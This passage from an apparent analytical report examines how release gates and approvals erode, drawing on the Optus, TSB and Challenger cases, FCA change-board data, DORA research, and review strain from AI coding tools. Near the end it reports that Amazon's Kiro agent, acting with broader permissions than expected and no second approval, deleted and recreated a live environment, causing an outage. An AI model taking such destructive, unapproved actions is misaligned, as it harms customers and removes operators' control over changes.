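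Other changes protect callers no matter who makes the next mistake. During the outage, Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few states. It first tested the service more than 13 hours in, after a call from the South Australian ambulance service. By February 2026, it was making about 2,000 test calls a day across small regions, according to TelSoc (2026). These tests could reveal a similar fault much sooner.

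The regulator sued Optus Mobile in July, alleging that the company broke its emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the theoretical total is about A$251 million. The case gives Optus a strong reason to repair its controls, even if no court ever decides which engineer was at fault.

### Does the term explain an accident or only label it?

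Almost any accident investigation will find departures from written rules, because people depart from them on ordinary days too. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick the departure that mattered and say that the group had normalized it. Used this way, the term only restates that people had become used to something that proved dangerous.

The term explains more when documents from before the accident show a standard, a departure from it that the group knew about, a decision to accept that departure, and later decisions that relied on the good results so far. The three main cases differ in how well they meet this test.

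| Case | Known warning beforehand | Decision to accept the risk | Evidence that past success influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Damaged O-rings on several flights | Formal reviews and repeated waivers | Strong |
| Rogers | None reported from the earlier phases | A formula lowered the rating | Strong, since the formula counted it |
| Optus | Doubts about the procedure | "No impact" rating, for unknown reasons | None published |

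Challenger fits the theory closely because Vaughan developed the theory from it. Rogers shows the influence of past success just as clearly, but it is not a clear case of normalized deviance. The earlier phases had caused no known damage that staff could get used to, and the Low rating came from the company's own process. Rogers needed a better formula, and warning staff against complacency would have left the faulty one in use. At Optus, the evidence so far supports a simpler explanation, that engineers used an outdated document and the checks failed to catch it.

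The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 came closer to an independent test of Vaughan's account, because it happened seven years after her book. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. NASA's requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the accident board found evidence of foam coming loose on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. After many safe landings, NASA had come to treat foam damage mainly as something to repair between flights. This matches the pattern Vaughan described, in a different part of the vehicle, but the support is limited because both accidents happened at NASA and Vaughan helped the board with its report.

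Accident investigations also leave out the teams that relaxed a check after a good run and suffered no harm, and without those cases nobody can tell how much relaxing a check raises the risk. A company with several years of change records could find out by comparing changes whose risk rating fell because of earlier successes with similar changes whose rating stayed the same, and counting the failures in each group. If changes with lowered ratings failed no more often, the company could keep giving them lighter checks. Serious outages may be too rare to appear in either group, so the count should include small faults and changes that engineers had to reverse.

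## Deadlines and the lowering of release standards

The cost of delaying a release is easier to see than the benefit of more testing. Suppose a week of extra testing costs a company £50,000 in lost income and has a 5% chance of preventing a £2 million failure. The week is worth £100,000 on average, twice what it costs. But 19 times out of 20 it prevents nothing, and the manager who asked for it seems to have wasted £50,000. Even when the testing does prevent the failure, colleagues see only a bug that someone fixed before release, and may never know how much damage it would have done.

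The costs also arrive at different times. A missed date embarrasses the manager at once, while a failure may come months later.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how such pressures can move a whole organisation toward an accident. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

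Managers ask for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures push work toward the third boundary. People constantly vary how they work to suit the day's conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. In doing so, they find cheaper and easier methods, and the methods that save time tend to stay. The organisation drifts toward the boundary even though nobody has decided to take more risk.

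Several layers of protection can hide the drift, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. A test team might drop a load test because it expects the canary to catch any problem, while the operations team shortens the canary because the release has passed its tests. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, excess passengers, overloaded trucks and time pressure all contributed, but the people responsible for them worked in different departments and companies, and none could easily see the combined effect.

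Rasmussen's model implies that an added safety margin may not last. If a company adds a week to its test schedule, for example, late development work may soon use it up. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter cost pressure, but only for as long as they continued. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible, and argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

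Rasmussen's model is a diagram without units, so it cannot predict how fast a team will drift or when it will reach the limit. He also drew on accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his evidence, like evidence from other accident investigations, leaves out organisations that stopped drifting in time.

### How a requirement can fall by 10% with each release

A simple calculation shows one way the drift can happen. Suppose a team requires 40 hours of testing for each release but, under time pressure, completes only 80% of whatever it requires. After each release, it moves the requirement halfway toward what it actually did:

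**next requirement = current requirement − ½ × (current requirement − testing done)**

The team falls short by 20% each release and removes half of that shortfall from the requirement, so the requirement drops by 10%. After *n* releases it is 40 × 0.9^*n* hours, or about 14 hours after ten.

| Release | Hours required | Hours done | Hours done if the requirement stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
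| 2 | 36.0 | 28.8 | 32 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 32 |
| 11 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 32 |

The team meets 80% of its requirement every time, so a report that gives only this percentage will show no change while testing falls by almost two-thirds. With a fixed requirement, the team still falls short, but testing stays at 32 hours.

How fast the requirement falls depends on both assumptions. If the team completes 95% of the required testing, the requirement is still 31 hours after ten releases. If it completes 80% but lowers the requirement by only a tenth of the gap each time, the requirement is about 33 hours. Keeping the requirement constant stops the decline in the model, but a real team that misses the same target every time may stop taking it seriously. It needs either to make time for the missing eight hours of testing or to decide openly that it doesn't need them.

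Hours are also a crude measure of testing. A team that automates its tests may check more in 14 hours than it used to in 40, and should then lower the requirement. In the model, however, the requirement falls only because the team failed to meet it.

Under this rule, temporary pressure can lower the testing requirement permanently. If the team is short of time for only four releases and always completes the required testing afterwards, the requirement will still fall to 26 hours and stay there, because there will be no further shortfall to prompt a review.

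### Erosion in a bank's lending centre

In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) found a similar effect in ordinary service work. American customers' satisfaction with services had fallen by five percentage points between 1994 and 2000. Oliva and Sterman suspected that services are especially prone to erosion because they depend heavily on labour and their quality is hard to see.

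Researchers built a mathematical model of a consumer lending centre at a major British bank, setting its values from the bank's records, interviews, observation of the work and statistical estimates. In the model, temporary increases in demand permanently lowered service standards and reduced revenue. The cause was a combination of the bank's rules for staffing and overtime, the way staff handled the work, and the quality they aimed for.

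Staffing rules can turn a month of rushed work into the normal pace. If managers decide how many people they need from the time each loan currently takes, they may mistake hurried work for higher productivity and see no reason to hire. A company can make the same mistake if it rushes testing for one release and then uses that testing time to plan the next.

The study supports the idea that standards can adjust to poor performance and stay low, but it concerns one lending centre and did not measure software testing. Testing standards may be even more vulnerable, because a team that tests too little may get no warning until a release fails, whereas customers can notice hurried service and take their business elsewhere.

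### TSB's plan to change platforms

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still used Lloyds' systems, and could continue to do so until 2024. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 expecting to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and run the British version.

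Sabadell wanted to finish by the end of 2017, so TSB planned backwards from that date, which is called right-to-left planning. A left-to-right plan starts with the work and arrives at a date. TSB called its first plan "aspirational" in its papers, and the board approved it in March 2016, before staff had finished defining what the platform needed to do. TSB later drew up a left-to-right plan but kept the November 2017 date. It had allowed two years for the whole programme, although nobody in Britain had taken less than three just to build a new platform of this kind.

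By September 2017, TSB knew it would miss the date. An internal report admitted that the target had been "based on very little information" but had served as a "forcing mechanism" to keep staff and suppliers working quickly. Nine days after deciding to make a new plan, and almost a month before finishing it, TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

The new plan was optimistic about user acceptance testing, in which the bank's staff check that each function does what they need. A consultancy had just forecast that the testing would take 33 weeks, until May 2018, or 23 weeks if TSB cut the number of tests to 38,848. TSB planned to complete slightly more tests than that, most of them by the end of December. When the board approved the plan on 24 October, the end of December was less than ten weeks away, but even under the shorter forecast the testing would take another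 18 weeks. Testing ended in April, and only after TSB had postponed some of the functions.

| Stage | March 2016 plan | October 2017 plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance testing ends | March 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018 |
| Load and resilience testing ends | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March | 17 April 2018 |
| Separate regression testing | Not listed | January 2018 | Did not take place |
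| Migration | 5 November 2017 | 15 March 2018 at the earliest | 20–22 April 2018 |

TSB's migration slipped by five and a half months, but user acceptance testing slipped by about a year. TSB had planned seven months between the two, which would have given it time to fix faults and test again, but it ended up with a few weeks at most. The gap between load testing and the migration shrank from three months to three days.

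TSB made up time by running tests in parallel that it had meant to run in sequence. This is risky because fixing a fault found by one test can invalidate the results of another. Some load tests also failed only because they began before the functions they needed were complete, and repeating them used up some of the time TSB had hoped to save.

The October plan included 15 principles for keeping the migration safe, and TSB departed from three of them. In those three, it had promised to do less work in parallel, to complete a clean trial transfer of data before the dress rehearsals, and to run a separate phase of regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that later changes have not broken anything. TSB did some regression testing alongside other work but ran out of time for the separate phase.

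### The test TSB ran in only one data centre

The new platform ran in two data centres at once, an active-active configuration in which they shared the load and each was supposed to take over if the other failed. TSB planned to test internet and mobile banking under heavy load with both data centres running. It had no separate copy of the platform for this, so it had to use the live one, which already served cash machines and some other services. A later independent review, quoted by Tech Monitor, found that the need to protect those services limited the testing TSB could do.

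At a meeting on 28 February 2018, TSB decided to test both centres. It later accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one, because testing both would have put cash machines out of action for three or four hours. Staff reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two could handle it easily.

A test of one centre cannot show whether two work together, so it would be enough only if capacity were the only concern. After the migration, a customer could log in through one centre and then have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login, so the customer would see a message that the session had expired. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the full test would probably have revealed the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority more cautiously calls the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the faults.

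TSB had also relied on assurances that suppliers had set up both centres correctly. It did not check the settings line by line, because that would have been a large, expensive job and seemed unlikely to find an error. This was reasonable if a full load test was going to follow, but TSB then dropped the load test, partly because it trusted the settings.

The deadline was only an indirect cause of this decision. TSB wanted to keep the cash machines running, and would have wanted this even with a later deadline. But it had promised to obtain a separate test platform before the migration, and postponed this because trial data transfers were occupying the system it meant to use. With more time, it could have run the full test there without disrupting the cash machines.

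Staff treated the choice as a technical matter. They made it informally, did not record it and did not take it to the committees responsible for such decisions. The final test report mentioned that the tests had used only one of the two centres, but only as a reason to expect better performance once both were running.

### The assurances the board accepted

As part of TSB's release gate, its board received a 972-page memo recommending the migration, with statements from each part of the bank that it was ready and opinions from the risk and audit departments. Several of these documents provided less assurance than they appeared to.

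SABIS wrote on 5 April that it was confident in the platform, and cited confirmations from its most important suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the suppliers' letters partly expressed expectations about work still to come, and that all but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation before the migration.

Each TSB department was originally supposed to confirm that the load tests covered its needs. Those discussions were taking too long, so in February TSB instead had the IT department confirm which tests had taken place. The other departments received a two-page summary of the results at 17:19 on the day before the board met. It did not mention any risk from testing only one data centre. The board does not appear to have learned that the responsibility had changed.

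TSB's independent risk reviewers stopped work on 8 April, two weeks before the migration, at the request of executives who did not want them to distract staff or raise new problems that nobody had time to fix. This made the gate less likely to catch a fault just when testing was most rushed. The reviewers' job was to find serious problems, and a serious problem that nobody has time to fix is a reason to postpone a release.

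On 10 April, when none of the departments' statements were complete, the board agreed to notify Lloyds that TSB was leaving. This ended TSB's right to take a copy of the old system instead. The directors also asked for an assessment of whether there had been enough testing. Executives said it would be ready on 18 April, the day of the final vote. By then, eight statements were complete and four were outstanding. The board approved the migration on condition that staff resolved the remaining issues, and by the next day staff reported that they had.

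TSB could not return to Lloyds' platform once it had transferred the data, so a mistaken approval would be very hard to reverse. It moved some services early but chose to move most customers together because a staged transfer would have been costly and difficult. It also believed that Lloyds would resist a staged transfer and that customers would have their accounts split between two systems. These are substantial reasons, but another bank's migration shows that a slower approach is possible. Computer Weekly quotes an account of a project in which IBM and a financial company rehearsed and reversed several trial migrations, then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else.

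### Harm, penalties and TSB's reply

TSB transferred the data successfully, but its online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. Customers who could not log in overloaded the phone lines and branches. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*, reports that up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks, and that the failure cost TSB £330 million. That is about two years of the savings Sabadell expected from the move. TSB received 225,492 complaints in the first year, paid £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal operation until December 2018.

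In December 2022, the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The Bank of England says the total would have been £69.5 million without the discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, according to its *Final notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO*. The law firm Freshfields dates that fine to April 2023 and says the grounds included poor oversight of suppliers and a failure to keep reassessing the plans.

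TSB's board commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Slaughter and May and published it in November 2019. The review called the platform "neither stable nor complete", according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*. The law firm concluded that the board had asked some good questions but had failed to put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, adds that the review criticised the bank's technology chief for an "ill-judged" assessment and for not alerting management to problems.

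In its reply, TSB (2019) disputed parts of the review. The board said it had relied on nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. Outside experts had also judged the programme's governance to be rigorous. TSB attributed much of the disruption to differences between the two data centres, which were supposed to be identical. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) reports that TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, complained that the decision to test only one had been "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board".

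The reply is convincing about the data-centre test, since the regulators agree that nobody took the decision to the board. It is weaker on the timetable, because the directors knew that staff had dropped the separate regression phase, were still testing in April and had not finished the readiness statements. The early transfers were also limited evidence, because those services were simpler than the full platform.

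IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, reported seeing no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports TSB's response that this was an early hypothesis after three days' work. The regulators' later accounts partly support TSB, since they describe detailed questions that each department had to answer. But the answers could depend on unfinished tests, workarounds and other people's confirmations, so the criteria did not ensure that the platform was ready.

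### The case for keeping a date

Delay would have carried risks for TSB too. In January 2018, the bank learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned that a delay beyond April could put more pressure on staff. It also thought that if TSB missed its dates in April and May, the bank would have to wait until at least August.

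Sabadell estimated the savings at £160 million a year, so waiting four months would have cost roughly £53 million. To pay for itself, the wait would have had to cut the chance of a £330 million failure by at least 16 percentage points. A one-month delay, had it been possible, would have had to cut it by about four. These figures leave out much of the harm to customers, which strengthens the case for waiting, but they show that more testing doesn't justify every delay. The data-centre test was a much easier choice, because it would have meant a few hours without cash machines.

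A fixed date can also force useful decisions. Without one, a team may keep adding features and never finish testing them. TSB postponed some mortgage and business banking functions until after the migration, so fewer things could go wrong that weekend. Removing an unfinished feature from a release is usually better than releasing it with less testing. A code freeze, the date after which nobody may change the program, also helps because it keeps test results valid. TSB froze its code on 8 April, less than two weeks before the migration.

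The regulators objected that TSB's target date was unrealistic for the amount of work, and that TSB did not properly examine why it kept falling behind. They did not object to TSB having a target. TSB maintained throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready, and the Prudential Regulation Authority accepted that this was TSB's view. But a promise to wait until a system is ready offers little protection if the meaning of "ready" can change as the date approaches.

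### When it is reasonable to test less

A team has a sound reason to drop a test if it can name the failures the test would catch and explain why they are unlikely, harmless or covered by another check. Suppose a team requires 40 hours of testing before each release, including eight on a payments module that the current release does not change. If automated tests already cover the connections to that module, the team can reasonably skip those eight hours. It should still require all 40 hours for the following release, unless past results show that the payments tests never find anything the automated tests miss.

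If the main argument for dropping a test is that time has run out, the standard is probably eroding. A team can check this by asking whether it would drop the same test if the release date were a month later. It would in the case of the payments module, but TSB would almost certainly have kept its separate regression phase, since it had planned the phase and gave it up for lack of time.

Recording the decision is necessary but not enough. TSB documented the loss of the regression phase and its board discussed it, yet the migration went ahead on schedule with no equivalent test. The decision about the data centres had a better reason, but nobody recorded it or assessed its risks, so nobody outside the IT department could challenge it. Shortly before the migration, the Prudential Regulation Authority had asked TSB for "a clear articulation of the risks which have been accepted and why". A proper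 answer would have had to explain how TSB knew that the data centres worked together.

Teams can spot gradual erosion by comparing their testing with the original requirement as well as the current one. In the earlier calculation, the team's tenth release gets 80% of the testing currently required but only 31% of the original 40 hours. Someone who saw the second figure would ask what had changed. This applies Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible, although the original requirement may have been too high or too low.

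It also helps to decide which tests are essential while the deadline is still far off. TSB did something similar when it set 15 principles in October 2017, but breaking one did not automatically change the migration date. A stricter rule would have required the board, each time, to either postpone the migration or approve a specific substitute for the missing protection. When TSB's risk department warned on 18 January that an April migration would probably break three principles, the board would still have had three months to choose.

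## High release volume and approval without review

Unlike TSB's board, which spent months on one very large change, many approval boards have so many changes to approve that each one gets very little attention.

### A million changes at financial firms

In February 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made to their live systems in 2019. The average firm made 35,000 that year, as King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, reports. As mentioned earlier, 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident. For major changes the rate was 3.8%, according to Pinsent Masons. The overall rate is low, but it meant 13,767 incidents, including about 80 per firm that affected customers. (These figures imply about 860,000 changes, so the rates may not cover the whole sample.)

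Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) adds that changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of high-severity ones. The FCA was unsure why emergency changes did slightly better than others. It suggested that staff may be more alert to the risk, or that an incident is often already open. The second explanation would make the 1.5% figure less reassuring, because staff might record new problems under the existing incident.

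Many of the firms sent major changes to a change advisory board. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had not rejected a single one. In a passage quoted by the software company Kosli, the FCA wrote that this "raises questions" about how well the boards work as a check. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), calls the practice "rubber-stamping" and suspects that firms were too generous when they told the regulator how well they assessed risk.

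### What a high approval rate can show

A good board would also approve most changes, because most changes are sound. Suppose three boards each review 1,000 major changes, and 60 of each board's changes would cause an incident.

| Board | Bad changes rejected | Good changes rejected | Approval rate | Incident rate among approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half the bad changes | 30 | 10 | 96% | 3.1% |
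| Rejects one change in ten at random | 6 | 94 | 90% | 6.0% |
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.0% |

The first board halves the number of incidents and still approves more changes than the second, whose review is a formality. A perfect board would approve 94% of changes. The FCA's figure of over 90% therefore doesn't show whether boards work well or do nothing.

A board can also be useful without rejecting changes. Teams may fix or withdraw a weak change before the meeting because they expect hard questions, or the board may ask for a better rollback plan and then approve the change. The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. Such a board can prevent outages by keeping two teams from changing connected systems on the same night, but the firm then needs another gate to find faults in the changes themselves.

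Having no rejections at all is stronger evidence of a problem, at least at a large firm. The FCA's figures imply that the average firm made roughly 2,800 major changes in 2019 and that about 100 of them caused incidents. A board that normally rejected one change in 100 would almost certainly reject at least one of 2,800. At a firm with only 50 major changes a year, the same board would have a 61% chance of rejecting none.

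### Research on external approval

DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, surveyed companies about their approval processes for *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager.

That figure partly reflects how DORA defines performance. It measures how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users, among other things, so a board that slows releases will lower a team's score even if it makes them safer. The more relevant finding is that DORA saw no evidence of lower failure rates where approval was more formal. (One sentence in the report appears to state the opposite about DORA's earlier research, but this is probably a slip, since the next paragraph cites the same 2014 study for finding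 no link.) Separate research in Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates.

In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, DORA's founders call external approval worse than having no approval process at all (the passage appears in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). A survey can't establish that, because organisations often add approvals after they have had problems, as DORA's *Streamlining change approval* notes. If an approval board cut a troubled company's failure rate from 20% to 15%, and companies without boards also had a rate of 15%, a survey would show no difference even though the board had prevented a quarter of the failures.

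DORA offers a plausible explanation of how approval could cause harm, and its survey data supported it. When approval is slow, teams release changes in larger batches. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a release of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Batching does not change the total number of faults, but engineers have ten changes to search when something breaks, and rolling back the release removes nine good changes along with the bad one.

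DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests, and that boards concentrate on coordination and on decisions that trade risk against time to market. The FCA's evidence is partly consistent with this advice. Firms that released often had fewer incidents, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year.

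### How much time each change gets

A board at a large firm may have too little time to review much. Suppose a tenth of 35,000 yearly changes go to one board that meets for two hours a week. It has to decide on about 67 changes at each meeting, with 1 minute 47 seconds for each. The FCA's figures imply that about 8% of changes are major, which is close to a tenth, but the single board and the two-hour meeting are assumptions. A real firm may have several boards, and their members may read the papers beforehand.

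To estimate what such a short review is worth, suppose that the chance of finding a fault rises with time but with diminishing returns:

**chance of finding a fault = 1 − e^(−*kt*)**

Here *t* is the number of minutes and *k* describes how quickly the reviewer finds faults. If ten minutes of review finds 80% of faults, *k* is about 0.16. Five minutes then finds 55%, and 1 minute 47 seconds finds 25%. These figures are also illustrative. The formula assumes that a reviewer with unlimited time would find every fault, but some faults appear only under real traffic.

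The board could spend its two hours differently. The table assumes that it can rank changes by risk before the meeting.

| How the board spends 120 minutes | Minutes per change | Share of all faults found |
|---|---|---|
| All 67 changes equally | 1.8 | 25% |
| 12 changes chosen at random | 10 | 14% |
| The 12 riskiest, with half of all faults | 10 | 40% |
| The 7 riskiest, with 60% of all faults | 17 | 56% |

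Concentrating on a few changes helps only if the ranking is good. If the board concentrates on 12 changes, it does better than with an even split only when those 12 contain more than 31% of the faults. The last row uses numbers from the risk model at Meta described earlier. A ranking of major changes at a bank might be much less accurate, since those changes have already been selected as the riskiest.

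Real review records support the idea that time and workload matter. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect. Developers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it, and so were reviewers of changes spread over many directories. The study recommends balancing reviewers' workloads to avoid fatigue, but fatigue is only one possible reason, since the busiest reviewers may also get the hardest code.

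### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even with enough time, people tend to miss things that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images for a target and varied how often one was present. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

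The effect has proved hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the searcher had not looked at. Adding a second searcher helped in some experiments but not others. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too.

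Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Their 102 participants looked for a T among shapes like an L, and one image in ten contained a T. Participants found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 images that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. They also took longer to decide that an image had no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so practice on one kind of target did little to help participants find another.

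Reading code is very different from scanning an image, so the 30% figure should not be applied directly to software review. But faulty changes are also rare. At an incident rate of 1.6%, a reviewer may approve dozens of sound changes between faulty ones. This rarity also makes most of the gate's alarms false, which weakens the gate further.

Reviewers' expectations can matter as much as what they have seen. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the models looked up at least one source in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and the wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The models were capable of finding the error, since they corrected it in every review where they looked up a line that exposed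 it. By the experiment's accounting, trusting the drafts saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and added 135 minutes of later repairs.

### A company that doubled its output of code

AI coding tools combine both problems, because they increase the number of changes and produce code that usually looks sound. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how this affects review.

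Researchers studied a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) merged per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they began using the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell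 from the data whether AI caused it. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how the counts changed for every 100 pull requests at the start.

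| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Almost all the additional pull requests were therefore approved without comment or went through without any human review, and the number in the last row rose ninefold.

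The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed level, and the changes under review were getting larger. If reviewers had read the extra changes as carefully as the old ones, they would probably have commented on more of them, unless the code had improved a great deal or the AI reviewer had already raised the same points. Any single silent approval may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

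The company's waiting times show the same shift. Late in the study, it began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, so fewer had to wait for careful human review. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours, and this figure fell in 2026. For changes that received a commented human review, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

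These unreviewed merges were not necessarily bypasses, because a company may decide that an AI review is enough for certain changes, just as it may authorise routine changes in advance. In the earlier model's terms, though, the human gate's coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.68 if faults were evenly spread.

**Quality after the change.** Output doubled, while the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a bug fix in the same repository than to add a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious faults that the AI reviewer missed, some sign of it should have appeared in these figures.

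The evidence from reverts is weaker than it first seems, because a developer with a fast coding tool may respond to a fault by writing a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also had no data on outages, and they warn that their measures would miss a gradual decline in maintainability. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that human review had been unnecessary.

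The company was also unusual in that it placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. Other reports from 2026 describe a similar strain on review but measure it less directly. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report in which teams describe growing pressure on reviewers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated workflows that CircleCI ran in August. Daily activity on unfinished branches of code had risen 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams were not delivering any faster. A backlog of changes waiting for review is a different problem from many changes skipping review, although a backlog creates pressure to skip it. The startup that Manji studied provides a direct count of unapproved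 merges, but the count is tiny.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages in late 2025 and early 2026 prompted the best-known argument over whether AI-assisted changes need more approval. Amazon disputes much of the press coverage.

The first outage came in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon tool that can carry out tasks on its own, change a system. Its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the service for 13 hours.

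Amazon replied the day after the Financial Times published its report. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI a "coincidence".

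The two accounts mostly agree on how the change got through. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". After the incident, it made peer review mandatory for production access.

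The December change therefore seems to have skipped an approval that would usually have applied. The access settings did not require anyone to review the change, so the problem was a gap in coverage rather than a careless approval, and Amazon's new peer review directly addresses that gap. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system, and a tool that acts quickly leaves less time for anyone to object.

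The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI coding assistant. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident happened outside AWS's services, but Amazon has not published enough detail to show whether it did.

In March 2026, Amazon discussed several outages on its shopping site at a regular operations meeting, after they had all occurred within about a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* linked the discussion to AI tools. Press reports also described a new rule that would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

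Amazon rejected this account as well. It said that the outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

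Amazon's statement on the March outages does not address whether any of the changes skipped formal approval. Its denial of a sign-off rule is also compatible with the peer review introduced after December, because that review applied to production access at AWS whether or not an engineer used AI. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for the company's software engineers that puts results ahead of the choice of tools.

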